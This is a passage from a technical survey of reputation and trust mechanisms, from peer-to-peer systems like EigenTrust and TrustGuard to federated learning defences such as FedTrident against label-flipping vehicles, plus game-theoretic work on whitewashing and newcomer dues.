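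Suppose three peers need to compute a new global score for peer 2, but no peer knows all the numbers involved. The three peers' own global scores are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and the shares of trust they give peer 2 are 0.2, 0 and 0.6. As in EigenTrust, each opinion counts in proportion to the global score of the peer that holds it, so the new score should be 1/2 × 0.2 + 1/3 × 0 + 1/6 × 0.6 = 0.2.

Each peer starts with a pair (x, w). The value x is the peer's own weighted opinion, which is 0.1 for peers 1 and 3 and 0 for peer 2. The value w is 1 for peer 2 and 0 for the others. In every step, each peer halves both values, keeps one half of each, sends the other halves to a random peer, and adds what it receives to what it kept. In the first step in the table, peer 1 sends to peer 3, and peers 2 and 3 send to peer 1. In the second step, peers 1 and 2 send to peer 3, and peer 3 sends to peer 2.

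| | Start (x, w) | After step 1 | After step 2 | x/w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer 1 | 0.1, 0 | 0.1, 0.5 | 0.05, 0.25 | 0.2 |
| Peer 2 | 0, 1 | 0, 0.5 | 0.05, 0.25 | 0.2 |
| Peer 3 | 0.1, 0 | 0.1, 0 | 0.1, 0.5 | 0.2 |

The method works because halving and sending never change the totals. The x values still add up to 0.2 and the w values to 1, and once the numbers have fully mixed, each peer's ratio equals the ratio of the totals. Two steps are enough here because the choice of partners was lucky. In general, the number of steps grows with the logarithm of the number of peers, so doubling the network adds a constant number of steps. The peers then repeat the procedure with the new scores until those settle too.

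Gossip changes how the network computes a score but hardly changes what the score means. It also relies on peers to pass on the numbers faithfully. If peer 3 had started with an x of 0.3, everyone would have agreed on 0.4, even though peer 3's global score of 1/6 limits its x to at most 1/6. The halving alone would not reveal the false value.

In *Reputation Aggregation in Peer-to-Peer Network Using Differential Gossip Algorithm*, Gupta and Singh (2012) argue that giving a peer the same score for every observer is wrong in principle, because a selfish peer may treat some partners better than others. In their method, each observer combines the gossiped average with reports from its direct neighbours, giving more weight to the neighbours it has more confidence in. Well-connected peers also send to several others in each step, because information at a hub would otherwise take many rounds to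 reach the small peers around it in networks with a few large hubs.

### Penalising peers that swing between good and bad

A peer can also time its cheating. It behaves well until its score is high, cheats until the score is nearly gone, and then behaves well again to rebuild it. Ageing helps limit the cheating because past good outcomes fade, but it also makes the score easier to rebuild because bad outcomes fade just as quickly.

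PeerTrust handles this with two time windows. It normally scores a peer on a recent period, about 100 transactions in the simulations. It also computes a score from the latest 20 transactions and uses that one if it is lower by more than a set margin. A peer with 90 good transactions followed by 10 bad ones scores 0.9 over the long window and 0.5 over the short one, so PeerTrust uses 0.5. Good behaviour never triggers the switch, so a score can fall quickly but only rises slowly.

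Srivatsa, Xiong and Liu, in *TrustGuard* (2005), build the same asymmetry into a formula. They divide time into intervals and compute

score = αR + βH + γ(R − H)

R is the peer's average rating in the current interval and H summarises its earlier intervals, so R − H measures how much its conduct has changed. The weight γ is smaller when conduct improves than when it gets worse. In one experiment, Srivatsa and colleagues set α to 0.2, β to 0.8, and γ to 0.05 for improvements and 0.2 for declines. With these values, a peer with a perfect history that behaves badly throughout one interval falls from 1 to 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, while a peer with an entirely bad history that behaves perfectly for one interval rises from 0 to only 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25.

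These weights don't follow the paper's advice to make γ for declines larger than β. With β at 0.8, following it would push the first peer's score below zero after a single bad interval. This would deter swinging, but it would also ruin the score of an honest peer that had one bad spell, so the milder weights seem sensible. Prost makes the opposite criticism of PeerTrust and TrustGuard, that weighted combinations let a strong signal make up for a weak one. It instead takes the lowest signal as the score. In simulations, this pushed colluders and fake identities down the ranking but made the ranking of honest participants less accurate.

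TrustGuard can also make the history H pessimistic by weighting each past interval by 1/R. An interval rated 0.2 then counts five times as much as one rated 1.0, and the two average 0.33 instead of 0.6.

The length of the history H strongly affects how much a peer is penalised for alternating between good and bad behaviour. Srivatsa and colleagues measured this penalty as the amount by which the peer's average behaviour exceeds its score. For peers that changed their behaviour every ten intervals, histories of 5, 10 and 15 intervals produced penalties in the ratio 0.63 : 1 : 3.02. A peer that knows the length of the history can time its changes so that its bad periods drop out of the record. TrustGuard can lengthen the history without storing more by keeping exact values for the recent past and averages over increasingly long periods before that, so that eight stored numbers cover about 256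 intervals.

### Which rules can run on a single server

The table compares the rules in their main versions. For PeerTrust and TrustGuard, that means weighting raters by similarity.

| Rule | Who supplies the evidence | How it weights raters | How fast the past fades | Same score for every observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EigenTrust | Peers that downloaded from the target | By their own global trust | It doesn't; all downloads count | Yes |
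| Beta | One observer, or many raters reporting to a centre | Equally, or by their own record | Gradually; at 0.95, an outcome loses half its weight in about 14 further outcomes | Yes, if a centre computes it |
| PeerTrust | Both parties to each transaction | By agreement with the observer | All at once, when an outcome leaves the window; the window shrinks after a decline | No |
| GossipTrust | Peers that downloaded from the target | By their own global score | The rule has no fading of its own | Yes |
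| TrustGuard | Both parties, with signed proof that the transaction took place | By agreement with the observer | Over a set number of intervals; bad ones can count for more | No |

*Decentralized Trust Management* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes direct trust, based on one's own dealings, from indirect trust, based on the experiences of others. A federated server needs only direct trust because it receives every client's updates.

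When the server is the only rater, much of what these systems do has no use. PeerTrust's similarity measure needs at least two raters, and gossip needs scores scattered over many computers. EigenTrust could still run with the server as the only rater and the only pre-trusted peer. All trust would then flow from the server to the clients and back, so each client's global trust would be the server's own rating of it multiplied by a constant.

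Even that rescaling would do some harm. Awasthi and Singh (2016) point out in *Absolute Trust* that normalised scores only rank peers, so when every peer offering a file is malicious, the ranking just picks out the least bad. To decide whether to exclude a client, a server needs a score with a fixed meaning. A beta rating of 0.3 means the same in a fleet of any size, but EigenTrust's scores add up to one, so their average is 0.05 among 20 vehicles and 0.01 among 100, however honest the vehicles are.

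Beta counting needs nothing except a series of good and bad outcomes, which a server can produce by testing each update. TrustGuard's formula can run on a server too, although it needs several outcomes per interval to form an average, and a vehicle that takes part in a dozen rounds doesn't supply many. Recent federated designs mostly use relatives of beta counting:

- *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* (2026) keeps a moving average of how consistently a filter accepts a client's updates. A moving average fades like the beta counts but carries no measure of uncertainty.
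- *VARS-FL* (2026) averages a client's last five quality scores and multiplies the result by the logarithm of one plus the number of rounds it has taken part in. This favours long service heavily. A client with 12 rounds and an average quality of 0.3 ranks above one with a single perfect round.
- Younesi and colleagues' *FLARE* (2025) combines three measurements: how consistent a client's updates are over time, how far they lie from other clients' updates, and how regularly the client takes part and responds.

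Jia and colleagues show that, under the beta rule, the expected difference between the ratings of honest and malicious clients approaches the difference between their pass rates on the test. If the test passes 90% of honest updates and 10% of poisoned ones, the expected rating after 12 outcomes is about 0.86 for an honest vehicle and about 0.14 for a malicious one. But if the test flags 60% of the updates from an honest vehicle that drives only on snow, its expected rating is 0.41, lower than its starting rating of 0.5.

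## How a federated server rates vehicles

Beta counting and similar methods start from a list of good and bad outcomes. In a federated fleet, the server has to produce that list by judging each update. It can test a vehicle's model on the server's own pictures, or compare an update with others from the same round or with the vehicle's earlier updates. Each method produces different errors, which end up in the rating.

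### What the server can measure

Testing is the most direct method. The server runs labelled pictures through a vehicle's model and counts how often the model labels water as "dry". This requires reliably labelled pictures of every road condition, and Liu and Papadimitratos criticise an earlier defence for vehicles because it depends on such a collection. Testing also takes time. Their test set for the six road conditions has 14,550 pictures, and ResNet-18, a fairly small image-recognition network, needs about two milliseconds per picture on a data-centre processor. Checking 20 updates one picture at a time would take about ten minutes a round, though processing pictures in batches is much faster. A vehicle's model may also do badly only because the vehicle had no photographs of water to train it on.

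A server can compare the updates from one round without seeing any images, but it needs a rule for interpreting similarity. Krum keeps the update closest to the others, on the assumption that similar updates are honest. The defence FoolsGold instead treats similarity as a sign of an attack, because attackers with a common goal may send more similar updates than honest vehicles with different data. In a simulation with 30 malicious vehicles out of 100, using EfficientNet-B1, Liu and Papadimitratos measured a source recall on water of 5% with Krum, 38% with no defence and 60% with FoolsGold. All the attackers relabelled water as dry, so they had the common goal that FoolsGold assumes.

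Comparing a vehicle with its own past avoids penalising it for differing from the rest of the fleet. A car that always drives on snow looks consistent, but so does a car that has relabelled water as dry since its first round. The comparison flags vehicles that change, such as an honest car infected with malware halfway through training, but it can also flag an honest car whose road conditions change in the first week of winter.

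### Younesi's FLARE, which combines several measurements

Younesi's *FLARE* computes three scores whenever a client takes part:

- **Consistency** is 0.7 times the client's previous consistency score plus 0.3 times the cosine similarity between its new update and the average of its earlier ones. Cosine similarity is 1 for updates that point in the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites.
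- **Distance** measures how far the update lies from the round's average, relative to the usual spread of each parameter. The score is 1 up to a distance of 2.5 and then falls as exp(−0.5 × (distance − 2.5)), so a distance of 4.5 gives 0.37.
- **Regularity** combines how often the client takes part with how steady its response times are.

The rating is a weighted sum of the three scores. In each round, the server gives more weight to scores that vary widely between clients and separate previously suspected clients from the others. But if all three scores lie between 0 and 1, the formula can't raise any weight above about 0.39, and every weight stays below 0.5 even after further adjustments for the stage of training and the suspected attack.

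One very bad score therefore does limited damage. If a client scores 0.68 for consistency, 0.87 for regularity and 0 for distance, its rating with equal weights is 0.52. The threshold for full participation starts at 0.5 and can rise to about 0.9 as the model converges. A client rated below the threshold keeps a share of its influence equal to its rating divided by the threshold, and loses all of it only if its rating is below half the threshold. Even at a threshold of 0.9, this client would keep 58% of its influence. Prost's objection to PeerTrust and TrustGuard, that a strong signal can make up for a weak one, applies here too.

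The threshold also falls when the server suspects many clients, for example by 0.15 if 30% look suspicious. Younesi and colleagues lower it to avoid excluding too many clients during an attack, but the lower threshold also makes it easier for a large group of attackers to stay.

A client's rating starts at 0.5, rises by 0.05 after each round in good standing and falls by 0.15 after any other round. In the published procedure, the server recalculates the rating from the three scores whenever a client takes part, so these fixed changes mainly affect clients that are waiting to be selected. While waiting, a client in good standing gains 0.05 per round without sending anything. With ten of 100 clients selected per round, the wait averages about nine rounds, enough to raise a rating from 0.5 to 0.95.

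Younesi and colleagues tested the system for 200 rounds on pictures of handwritten digits, house numbers and everyday objects. When malicious clients sent random noise, accuracy on the everyday objects fell from 92% when 5% of clients were malicious to 85% when 30% were. Gradually reducing a suspicious client's influence was the most useful component. Removing it lowered accuracy by 8.4 points on average, compared with 2.8 points for removing the regularity score.

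Younesi and colleagues measured detection with the F1 score, which combines false alarms and missed attackers into one number, with 1 as a perfect result. Against label-flipping, the system scored 0.93 on digits and 0.79 on everyday objects. Against ALIE, an attack in which colluding clients imitate the statistics of honest updates, it scored 0.29 on everyday objects and 0.23 on house numbers. Combining three measurements helps little when an attacker can look ordinary on all of them. The scores may also partly reflect how well the system recognises honest clients, since it scored 0.96 on digits even when there were no attackers to detect.

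### When the server can't see single updates

All these comparisons require the server to read each vehicle's update separately. This creates a privacy risk, because the server's operator may be able to reconstruct information about a vehicle's data from its update. Secure aggregation removes this risk by revealing only the sum of the updates.

In a common design, each pair of vehicles agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose three vehicles want to change a parameter by 0.2, 0.3 and −0.1. The first and second share the number 5, the first and third share 8, and the second and third share 2.

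- The first sends 0.2 + 5 + 8 = 13.2.
- The second sends 0.3 − 5 + 2 = −2.7.
- The third sends −0.1 − 8 − 2 = −10.1.

The total is 0.4, the same as without the random numbers, but none of the three messages reveals a vehicle's own change. The server can still test the averaged model and discard it, but it can no longer tell which vehicle spoiled the average. It can therefore rate vehicles on almost nothing except whether they send their updates on time. Cryptographic methods can run some checks on hidden updates, but Younesi and colleagues consider them too slow for many large systems.

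In their alternative, each client caps the length of its update at C, then adds random noise with a standard deviation of σC to every parameter before sending it. The total length of the noise is about σC times the square root of the number of parameters. Their smallest model has 431,000 parameters, so with σ = 1 the noise would be more than 650 times as long as the longest permitted update. Two updates from the same client would then have a cosine similarity near zero, whatever the client did. To keep the noise no longer than the longest permitted update, σ would have to be about 0.0015 or less, which offers hardly any privacy.

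Younesi and colleagues offer weak evidence that a server could rate clients under strong privacy protection. They conclude that privacy and rating are compatible because removing the privacy mechanism lowered accuracy by only 1.8 points on average. But the noise that such a mechanism adds normally lowers accuracy, so removing it should have raised accuracy.

### How FedTrident finds poisoned updates

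FedTrident assumes the server is trustworthy and lets it see each update, but uses pseudonym certificates to hide which vehicle sent each one. FedTrident is the third in a line of defences that began with vehicular FLARE, in which Liu and Papadimitratos clustered the updates and counted how often each vehicle's updates looked poisoned. Their *DEFEND* (2025) replaced the count with a rating. FedTrident followed in March 2026 with a different detection score, a penalty that grows with repeated detections, and a way to remove an excluded vehicle's past influence.

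All three concentrate on the last layer of the network, which has one output neuron for each possible answer. An honest vehicle and one that relabels water as dry disagree mainly about the neurons for "water" and "dry". In ResNet-18, these two neurons have about 1,000 of the network's 11 million parameters, so looking only at them removes a great deal of irrelevant variation. The server doesn't know in advance which classes the attackers have chosen, so FedTrident works this out in every round:

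1. For each vehicle and output neuron, the server subtracts the old parameters from the new ones. The length of the result shows how much the vehicle changed that neuron.
2. For each neuron, it adds up these lengths across all vehicles. It also computes their disagreement, which is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between each vehicle's change and the mean change.
3. It multiplies the total length by (1 + disagreement) and takes the two neurons with the highest results as the ones under attack.
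4. Using only the changes to those two neurons, it splits the vehicles into two clusters. The method, a Gaussian mixture model, treats the updates as coming from two bell-shaped clouds and estimates how likely each update is to belong to either.
5. It discards the denser cluster, a choice that coordinated attackers can exploit, and averages the remaining updates with equal weights.

Suppose 14 honest vehicles each change the "water" neuron by a length of 1 in one direction, and six malicious ones change it by 1 in the opposite direction. The mean change points in the honest vehicles' direction, so the average cosine similarity to it is (14 − 6)/20 = 0.4 and the disagreement is 0.6. The total length is 20, so the neuron's result is 20 × (1 + 0.6) = 32. If all 20 vehicles change the "ice" neuron by 1.2 in the same direction, its total length is 24, its disagreement is 0 and its result is 24.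 FedTrident therefore ranks "water" above "ice", while DEFEND, which uses length alone, would rank "ice" higher.

FedTrident and DEFEND always form two clusters, even if every vehicle is honest. Vehicular FLARE used HDBSCAN, a clustering method that needs no fixed number of clusters, because some rounds may contain no poisoned updates. When 30 of 100 vehicles are malicious and each round selects 20 at random, fewer than one round in a thousand includes no malicious vehicles. But such rounds become common if the defence works. With perfect detection, FedTrident excludes a malicious vehicle at its third appearance, on average around round 15. By round 30, only about one of the 30 attackers would remain.

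For the second half of training, the server would then split groups of almost entirely honest vehicles into clusters and penalise the members of the denser one. Liu and Papadimitratos don't report how many honest vehicles the system flags or excludes, so the harm this does is unknown.

### From a count to a rating

Vehicular FLARE counts each vehicle's detections and excludes the vehicle once the count passes a limit. The count never falls, no matter how many good updates follow. DEFEND and FedTrident give each vehicle a rating between 0 and 1, starting at 0.80, and exclude the vehicle if its rating reaches 0.

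| Defence | Cost of a detection | Gain from a good update | Detections in a row that exclude a newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicular FLARE | One added to the count | None | Depends on the limit |
| DEFEND | 0.20 | 0.05 | Four |
| FedTrident | 0.15 × number of detections in a row | 0.05 | Three |

In FedTrident, the first detection lowers a newcomer's rating from 0.80 to 0.65, and the second lowers it to 0.35. The third carries a penalty of 0.45, which is more than the remaining rating, so the rating drops to 0 and the server excludes the vehicle. A good update resets the penalty to 0.15.

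A vehicle with the maximum rating of 1 drops to 0.85, 0.55 and 0.10 after its first three detections, and the fourth excludes it. A vehicle with a long good record can therefore be detected only one more time before exclusion than a vehicle with no record. A newcomer, including a vehicle that returns under a new identity, can reach the maximum with only four good updates.

### How many false alarms an honest vehicle can survive

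Suppose the test flags a vehicle's updates with probability p, independently in each round it joins, and ignore the upper limit of 1 on ratings. The vehicle's rating rises by 0.05 with probability 1 − p, so its average gain per round is 0.05(1 − p).

The average penalty depends on how long runs of detections last. The current run contains at least one detection with probability p, at least two with probability p², and so on. Once the vehicle has taken part in a few rounds, the average length is therefore p + p² + p³ + … = p/(1 − p), and the average penalty is 0.15p/(1 − p). The rating stays level on average when

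0.15p/(1 − p) = 0.05(1 − p), or 3p = (1 − p)²

The solution is p = (5 − √21)/2, or about 0.21. An honest vehicle drifts towards exclusion if the test flags it more often than this, and an attacker tends to stay if the test flags it less often.

For DEFEND, the equation is 0.20p = 0.05(1 − p), which gives p = 0.20. FedTrident's growing penalty therefore hardly changes the rate of false alarms a vehicle can tolerate, although it excludes persistent offenders sooner. Vehicular FLARE's count has no break-even point, so any vehicle with occasional false alarms will reach the limit if training continues long enough.

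A simulated vehicle takes part in only about 12 rounds, so a slow drift may not exclude it in time. The table applies FedTrident's full rule, including the upper limit, to 12 rounds.

| Share of the vehicle's updates that the test flags | Chance of exclusion within 12 rounds |
|---|---|
| 10% | Under 1% |
| 30% | 21% |
| 60% | 88% |
| 90% | Over 99% |

When the test flags 10% of honest updates and 90% of poisoned ones, the rule works very well, far better than excluding vehicles at the first flag. But if a car drives only on snow and the test flags 60% of its updates, the rule will very probably exclude it before training ends.

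These figures also assume that false alarms are independent. Three detections spread over 12 rounds lower a vehicle's reputation by 0.45, and the nine good updates restore it if the upper limit on reputation doesn't block any of the gains. Three detections in a row exclude a newcomer. The growing penalty is based on the assumption that a run of detections indicates malice, but a week of snow can also cause a run of false alarms.

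An attacker can stay near the break-even point by poisoning only some of its updates. If the test catches 90% of poisoned updates, an attacker that poisons 23% of its rounds has an overall detection rate of 0.21 and gets a poisoned update through in about 2% of its rounds. Without ratings, it could poison every round and get 10% through. If the test catches only half, the attacker can poison 42% of its rounds and get 21% through, compared with 50% without ratings. Ratings reduce the share that gets through in both cases, and the proportional reduction is larger with the better test.

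In *MURIM*, Madabushi, Wasif and Cho (2025) measured a similar trade-off between catching cheats and keeping honest clients. Their server rates each client by whether its response times match the computing power it reports and whether its updates match the agreed amount of privacy noise. They simulated 100 clients, ten of which lied. With evenly distributed data, every threshold they tried removed all ten liars and no honest clients.

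With uneven data, no threshold removed every liar while keeping every honest client. On an income data set, the loosest threshold kept all the honest clients but left in an average of 1.4 liars. The first threshold that removed all the liars also removed five honest clients, and the strictest removed ten honest clients. These liars used an attack other than label flipping, but the difficulty is the same because honest clients with unusual data score much like dishonest ones.

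### Removing an excluded vehicle's past influence

Excluding a vehicle prevents further damage but leaves its earlier updates in the model. FedTrident therefore subtracts them, a process called machine unlearning. The server keeps a running total of the changes it has accepted from each vehicle. When it excludes a vehicle, it divides that vehicle's total by the average number of updates accepted in those rounds and subtracts the result from the shared model.

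Suppose the server accepted two poisoned updates before it caught the vehicle, and each lowered one parameter of the "water" neuron by 0.07. If the server accepted 14 updates in each of those rounds, the two together lowered the shared parameter by 0.14/14 = 0.01, so the server now adds 0.01 back.

The subtraction is only an approximation, because every later round started from a model that contained the poison. Honest vehicles may have already repaired part of the damage, in which case the subtraction overcorrects. Liu and Papadimitratos include a correction for these later effects in their derivation but drop it, arguing that it is smaller when the server excludes the vehicle early. An exact answer would require retraining without the vehicle.

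The running total for each vehicle is as large as the model, which for ResNet-18 is about 43 megabytes. Storage comes to 4.3 gigabytes for 100 vehicles and 43 terabytes for a million. Wrongful exclusion also does more harm. If the server excludes an honest car that drives on snow, it loses the car's future updates and also subtracts much of what its earlier updates added to the model.

### Results in the simulated fleet

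Liu and Papadimitratos tested FedTrident on their simulated fleet, with 30 of the 100 vehicles malicious. The vehicles learned three separate tasks, and the attackers relabelled one class in each:

- road condition, with water relabelled as dry
- surface material, with gravel relabelled as asphalt
- unevenness, with severely uneven roads relabelled as smooth.

They repeated this with six network designs. The table gives average percentages over the 18 combinations of task and network.

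| | No defence | DEFEND | FedTrident | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source recall | 33.4 | 71.6 | 81.1 | 76.3 |
| Attack success rate | 40.9 | 8.1 | 3.4 | 5.2 |
| Overall accuracy | 70.7 | 76.8 | 79.1 | 80.3 |

FedTrident removes nearly all the measured damage. In a harder test with 27 classes, where attackers relabelled wet mud as dry, smooth asphalt, the attack success rate averaged 0.6%, compared with 0.3% without an attack. With DeiT-Tiny, another of the six networks, attack success on water never exceeded 5.6% as the share of malicious vehicles rose to 40%.

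To see which parts mattered, Liu and Papadimitratos ran detection alone, then added exclusion, and then also subtracted past updates. Exclusion raised source recall by 11.26 points on average and lowered attack success by 4.64. This is the clearest evidence that a rating adds something to a test that already discards suspicious updates, because the test misses some poisoned updates and an excluded vehicle can't send more. Subtracting past updates raised source recall by another 4.78 points and lowered attack success by another 2.71.

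The growing penalty seems to contribute little. FedTrident without subtraction can be compared directly with DEFEND on ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B1 across all three tasks. Both averaged 79.4% source recall, and attack success was slightly lower with DEFEND, at 5.0% against 5.9%. On these two networks, FedTrident's advantage therefore comes from the subtraction rather than from its new detection score or rating rule.

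Subtraction may also explain why FedTrident recognises the attacked class better than an unattacked model does. With ResNet-18 and water as the attacked class, source recall was 72% without an attack, 75% with detection and exclusion, and 88% after subtraction was added. Poisoned updates push the model away from answering "water", so subtracting too much of them would push it towards that answer. This would raise source recall without improving overall accuracy, which is no higher than without an attack.

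Such results may not carry over to other networks, as DEFEND's record shows. In the DEFEND paper, Liu and Papadimitratos tested it on three networks, where source recall averaged 79.8%, slightly above the 77.2% without an attack. The FedTrident experiments added three more networks, on which DEFEND averaged only about 63%, compared with 75% without an attack. FedTrident did well on all six, but it has not been similarly tested on networks chosen later.

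The simulated vehicles also have less uneven data than the difficult cases described earlier. Liu and Papadimitratos divided the photographs using a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random mixtures. Smaller values of its parameter α make the mixtures more uneven, and they tried values of 1 and above. With six equally common conditions and α = 1, a vehicle's most frequent condition makes up about 41% of its photographs on average. Only about one vehicle in 500 has 80% or more from a single condition, so a car that sees only snow practically never occurs. Younesi and colleagues used values down to 0.1, but for digits, house numbers and everyday objects rather than roads.

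### Attackers that change their target

Attackers may also try to mislead the detection by changing the false labels they assign. Wet roads look more like standing water than dry roads do, so it is less conspicuous to start by relabelling water as "wet". In one experiment, Liu and Papadimitratos had all malicious vehicles relabel water as wet for the first ten rounds and as dry for the remaining 50. The table compares this attack with the fixed one, using EfficientNet-B1.

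| Defence | Source recall, fixed target | Attack success, fixed target | Source recall, changing target | Attack success, changing target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.1 | 33.0 | 37.2 | 36.9 |
| Vehicular FLARE | 62.0 | 16.1 | 64.9 | 18.2 |
| DEFEND | 80.4 | 5.4 | 69.6 | 10.2 |
| FedTrident | 84.4 | 3.9 | 78.9 | 2.9 |

DEFEND lost almost 11 points of source recall and FedTrident lost between five and six. Both identify the attacked neurons again each round, so they don't keep searching the old ones after the target changes. Ratings also carry over, so a vehicle caught relabelling water as wet starts the second phase with a lower score. However, each vehicle appears only about twice in ten rounds, so few attackers would have reached the three detections needed for exclusion before the switch. The attackers also all switched in the same round and always shared a target, so they were as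 easy to group together as before.

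## Returning under a new identity

Excluding a poisoning vehicle helps only as long as the vehicle stays out. If it can come back under a new identity, it swaps its ruined rating for the newcomer score. This whitewashing pays when

N − C > V

- V is what the attacker can still expect to achieve under its old identity.
- N is what it can expect to achieve under a new one.
- C is the cost of the new identity, in the same units.

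An attacker with a high rating has a large V, so it is better off keeping its identity. An excluded client has a V of zero, so it gains by returning whenever N is larger than C.

Ratings exist to make V small for cheats, so a designer can change only C and N. The designer can raise C by making identities more expensive, for instance through fees or certificates, or lower N by treating newcomers worse. Lowering N also hurts real newcomers, because nobody can tell them from returning cheats.

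### Why newcomers have to pay dues

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, calculated how badly a community has to treat newcomers if members can change their names freely. In their model, members of a large population meet in random pairs and play a prisoner's dilemma. Both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, and each earns the following points.

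| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 1 | −1 |
| Player defects | 2 | 0 |

Defecting earns one point more whatever the partner does, yet two defectors each earn less than two cooperators. At the end of each period, new players replace a fraction α of the existing ones. With α = 0.1, a player stays for ten periods on average. Everyone can see each name's past actions, but any player can take a new name at any time and then looks exactly like a new arrival.

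With permanent names, a simple rule would sustain full cooperation: cooperate with everyone except players who broke the rule in the previous period. The rule fails when new names are free, because a player can defect in one period and return in the next as a newcomer, and everyone cooperates with newcomers.

Collective punishment doesn't depend on names. If everyone stopped cooperating forever after a single defection, nobody would have a reason to defect, but one malicious player or one mistaken keystroke would end cooperation for good. Punishing everyone for a limited time doesn't solve this, because in a large population somebody makes a mistake in almost every period.

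What does work is to make newcomers "pay their dues". When a veteran in good standing meets a newcomer, the newcomer has to cooperate and the veteran defects with some probability q. If the population is large and mistakes are rare, q follows from a short calculation:

1. A player that breaks the rule gains one point immediately.
2. A newcomer meets a veteran with probability 1 − α and then loses two points with probability q. Its first period is therefore worth 1 − 2(1 − α)q.
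3. A veteran meets a newcomer with probability α and then gains an extra point with probability q, so its period is worth 1 + αq.
4. The difference is (2 − α)q. A cheat that changes its name pays this difference only if it is still in the game in the next period, which has probability 1 − α.

Players gain nothing by cheating when (1 − α)(2 − α)q is at least 1. For α = 0.1, q has to be about 0.58. A newcomer's first period is then worth −0.05 points, and a veteran's period is worth 1.06. The average over all players is 1 − α/(2 − α), or 0.95, so the community loses about 5% of what full cooperation would bring. If players stay for only five periods on average, the loss is 11%.

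Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does significantly better. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no single player gains by deviating. The theorem holds for α below 0.3, when mistakes are rare but the population is large enough for them to keep happening. They first show that veterans must earn enough more than newcomers, on average, to make starting again unattractive. They then show that the least wasteful way to create this difference is for veterans to defect against newcomers. The newcomer loses two points and the veteran gains one, which opens a gap of three points for a combined loss of one. Letting newcomers begin with small stakes is more wasteful, because nobody gains what they lose.

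The theorem concerns players who will cooperate if it benefits them. The model includes a few malicious players, but mainly to make collective punishment unworkable, and the dues are meant to keep everyone else honest. A vehicle that wants to cause accidents may accept the dues. Treating newcomers worse delays such an attacker, and the value of the delay depends on how much of the training is over before the attacker can do harm again.

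### Tit-for-tat and strangers

In *The Evolution of Cooperation under Cheap Pseudonyms*, Feldman and Chuang study populations in which successful strategies spread. They begin with tit-for-tat, which cooperates with a stranger and then copies the partner's last move. In their prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 3 points each and two defectors get 1 each. When one player defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

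Tit-for-tat can compete with defectors that keep their names, if games last long enough. But a whitewasher that always defects and changes its name after every round gets 5 points a round, while tit-for-tat players get 3 from each other. Cooperating with strangers only half the time doesn't help tit-for-tat players. It lowers the whitewashers' average to 3 points a round, but their own average drops to 2.25, because many of their games start with a defection and never reach mutual cooperation. Feldman and Chuang show that whitewashers outscore tit-for-tat players whenever the probability of cooperating with a stranger is above zero.

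Charging a fee for names changes this. Suppose the fee is C points and there is a 90% chance of another round. A whitewasher pays the fee every round, while a tit-for-tat player pays it once. Tit-for-tat is then safe if C is above 2/0.9, or about 2.2 points. If C is between 2.2 and 4, a habitual defector earns less than the cooperators but still does better by changing its name each round than by keeping it. Above 4, even a habitual defector does better by keeping its name.

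Tit-for-tat uses only a player's own experience. Feldman and Chuang also model a shared reputation, in which players help anyone with a good record and help strangers with probability p. If half the players start with good records, these players can drive out whitewashers only if p is below one half. Once the whitewashers are gone, the population's welfare is proportional to p, so at p = 0.4 it is 40% of what it would be if everyone always helped.

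That is a much larger loss than the 5% in Friedman and Resnick's example, and much of the difference comes from how the two models record a refusal. In Feldman and Chuang's model, a player that turns a stranger away gets a bad record for it. Others then refuse to help that player, and their records suffer too. In Friedman and Resnick's model, a veteran that collects dues stays in good standing. A reputation system that distrusts newcomers should therefore not let that distrust affect its ratings. For example, a federated server that gives a new vehicle's update less weight shouldn't also record that update as bad.

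### Hiding an identity in the laboratory

Kamei (2015), in *Endogenous Reputation Formation*, tested how people behave when they can choose whether to build a reputation. Participants at the University of Michigan played repeated prisoner's dilemmas in groups of four, with a random partner from the group each period. After each period, there was a 95% chance of another. Before each period, participants chose whether to show or hide their identification number. If they showed it, either their partner or the whole group could later look up how they had played in that period.

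When hiding their numbers was free, participants hid them in 39.5% of cases if only the partner could see the record and in 30.0% if the whole group could. Cooperation was 32 and 19 percentage points lower, respectively, than in sessions where numbers were always visible. Those who hid cooperated at most about one time in eight. When hiding cost 2 points, participants hid their numbers in 3.3% and 2.9% of cases, respectively, and cooperation returned to roughly the level in sessions where numbers were always visible.

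The fee was surprisingly effective, given that defecting against a cooperating partner earned 30 points instead of 25, so a fee of 2 still left a profit of 3. Kamei suggests that paying to hide also makes a partner more suspicious, but that part of the effect may not carry over to whitewashing. Partners knew that an anonymous participant had chosen to hide, whereas a whitewasher looks like a newcomer. The participants were also playing for modest sums of money. The experiment is good evidence that a small charge deters opportunists, but weaker evidence that it would deter someone who has already decided to sabotage a road-condition model.

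### Disposable identities in EigenTrust

EigenTrust sets N as low as possible, since newcomers and proven cheats both have a global trust of zero. Its weak point is that it reserves 10% of download choices for peers with zero trust. In threat model E, an attacker brings thousands of peers into the network. Each sends one bad file when selected, then disconnects, and a new identity replaces it. Kamvar and colleagues discuss this attack but don't simulate it.

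Suppose ten honest newcomers offer a popular file and answer every request. They split the 10% of downloads reserved for newcomers, so each gets 1% and waits about 100 requests for its first chance to earn trust. If an attacker adds 990 disposable peers that also answer every request, each honest newcomer's share falls to 0.01% and its average wait rises to 10,000 requests. The attack mainly hurts the newcomers the reserve is meant to help. Downloaders are much better protected, because the attacker can't get more than the reserved 10% of choices.

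Replacing each identity after one bad file adds little to the attack, because a cheat with a score of zero is already in the same pool as newcomers. The attack depends on having very many identities at once, so Kamvar and colleagues call it a Sybil attack and propose making identities harder to obtain.

A federated server that reserved places for newcomers would face the same problem. If it kept two of the 20 places in each round for vehicles with no record, an attacker with enough new identities could fill both every time. Then 10% of the updates averaged in each round would be poisoned unless a defence caught them, however highly the other 18 vehicles were rated.

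### How federated systems treat newcomers

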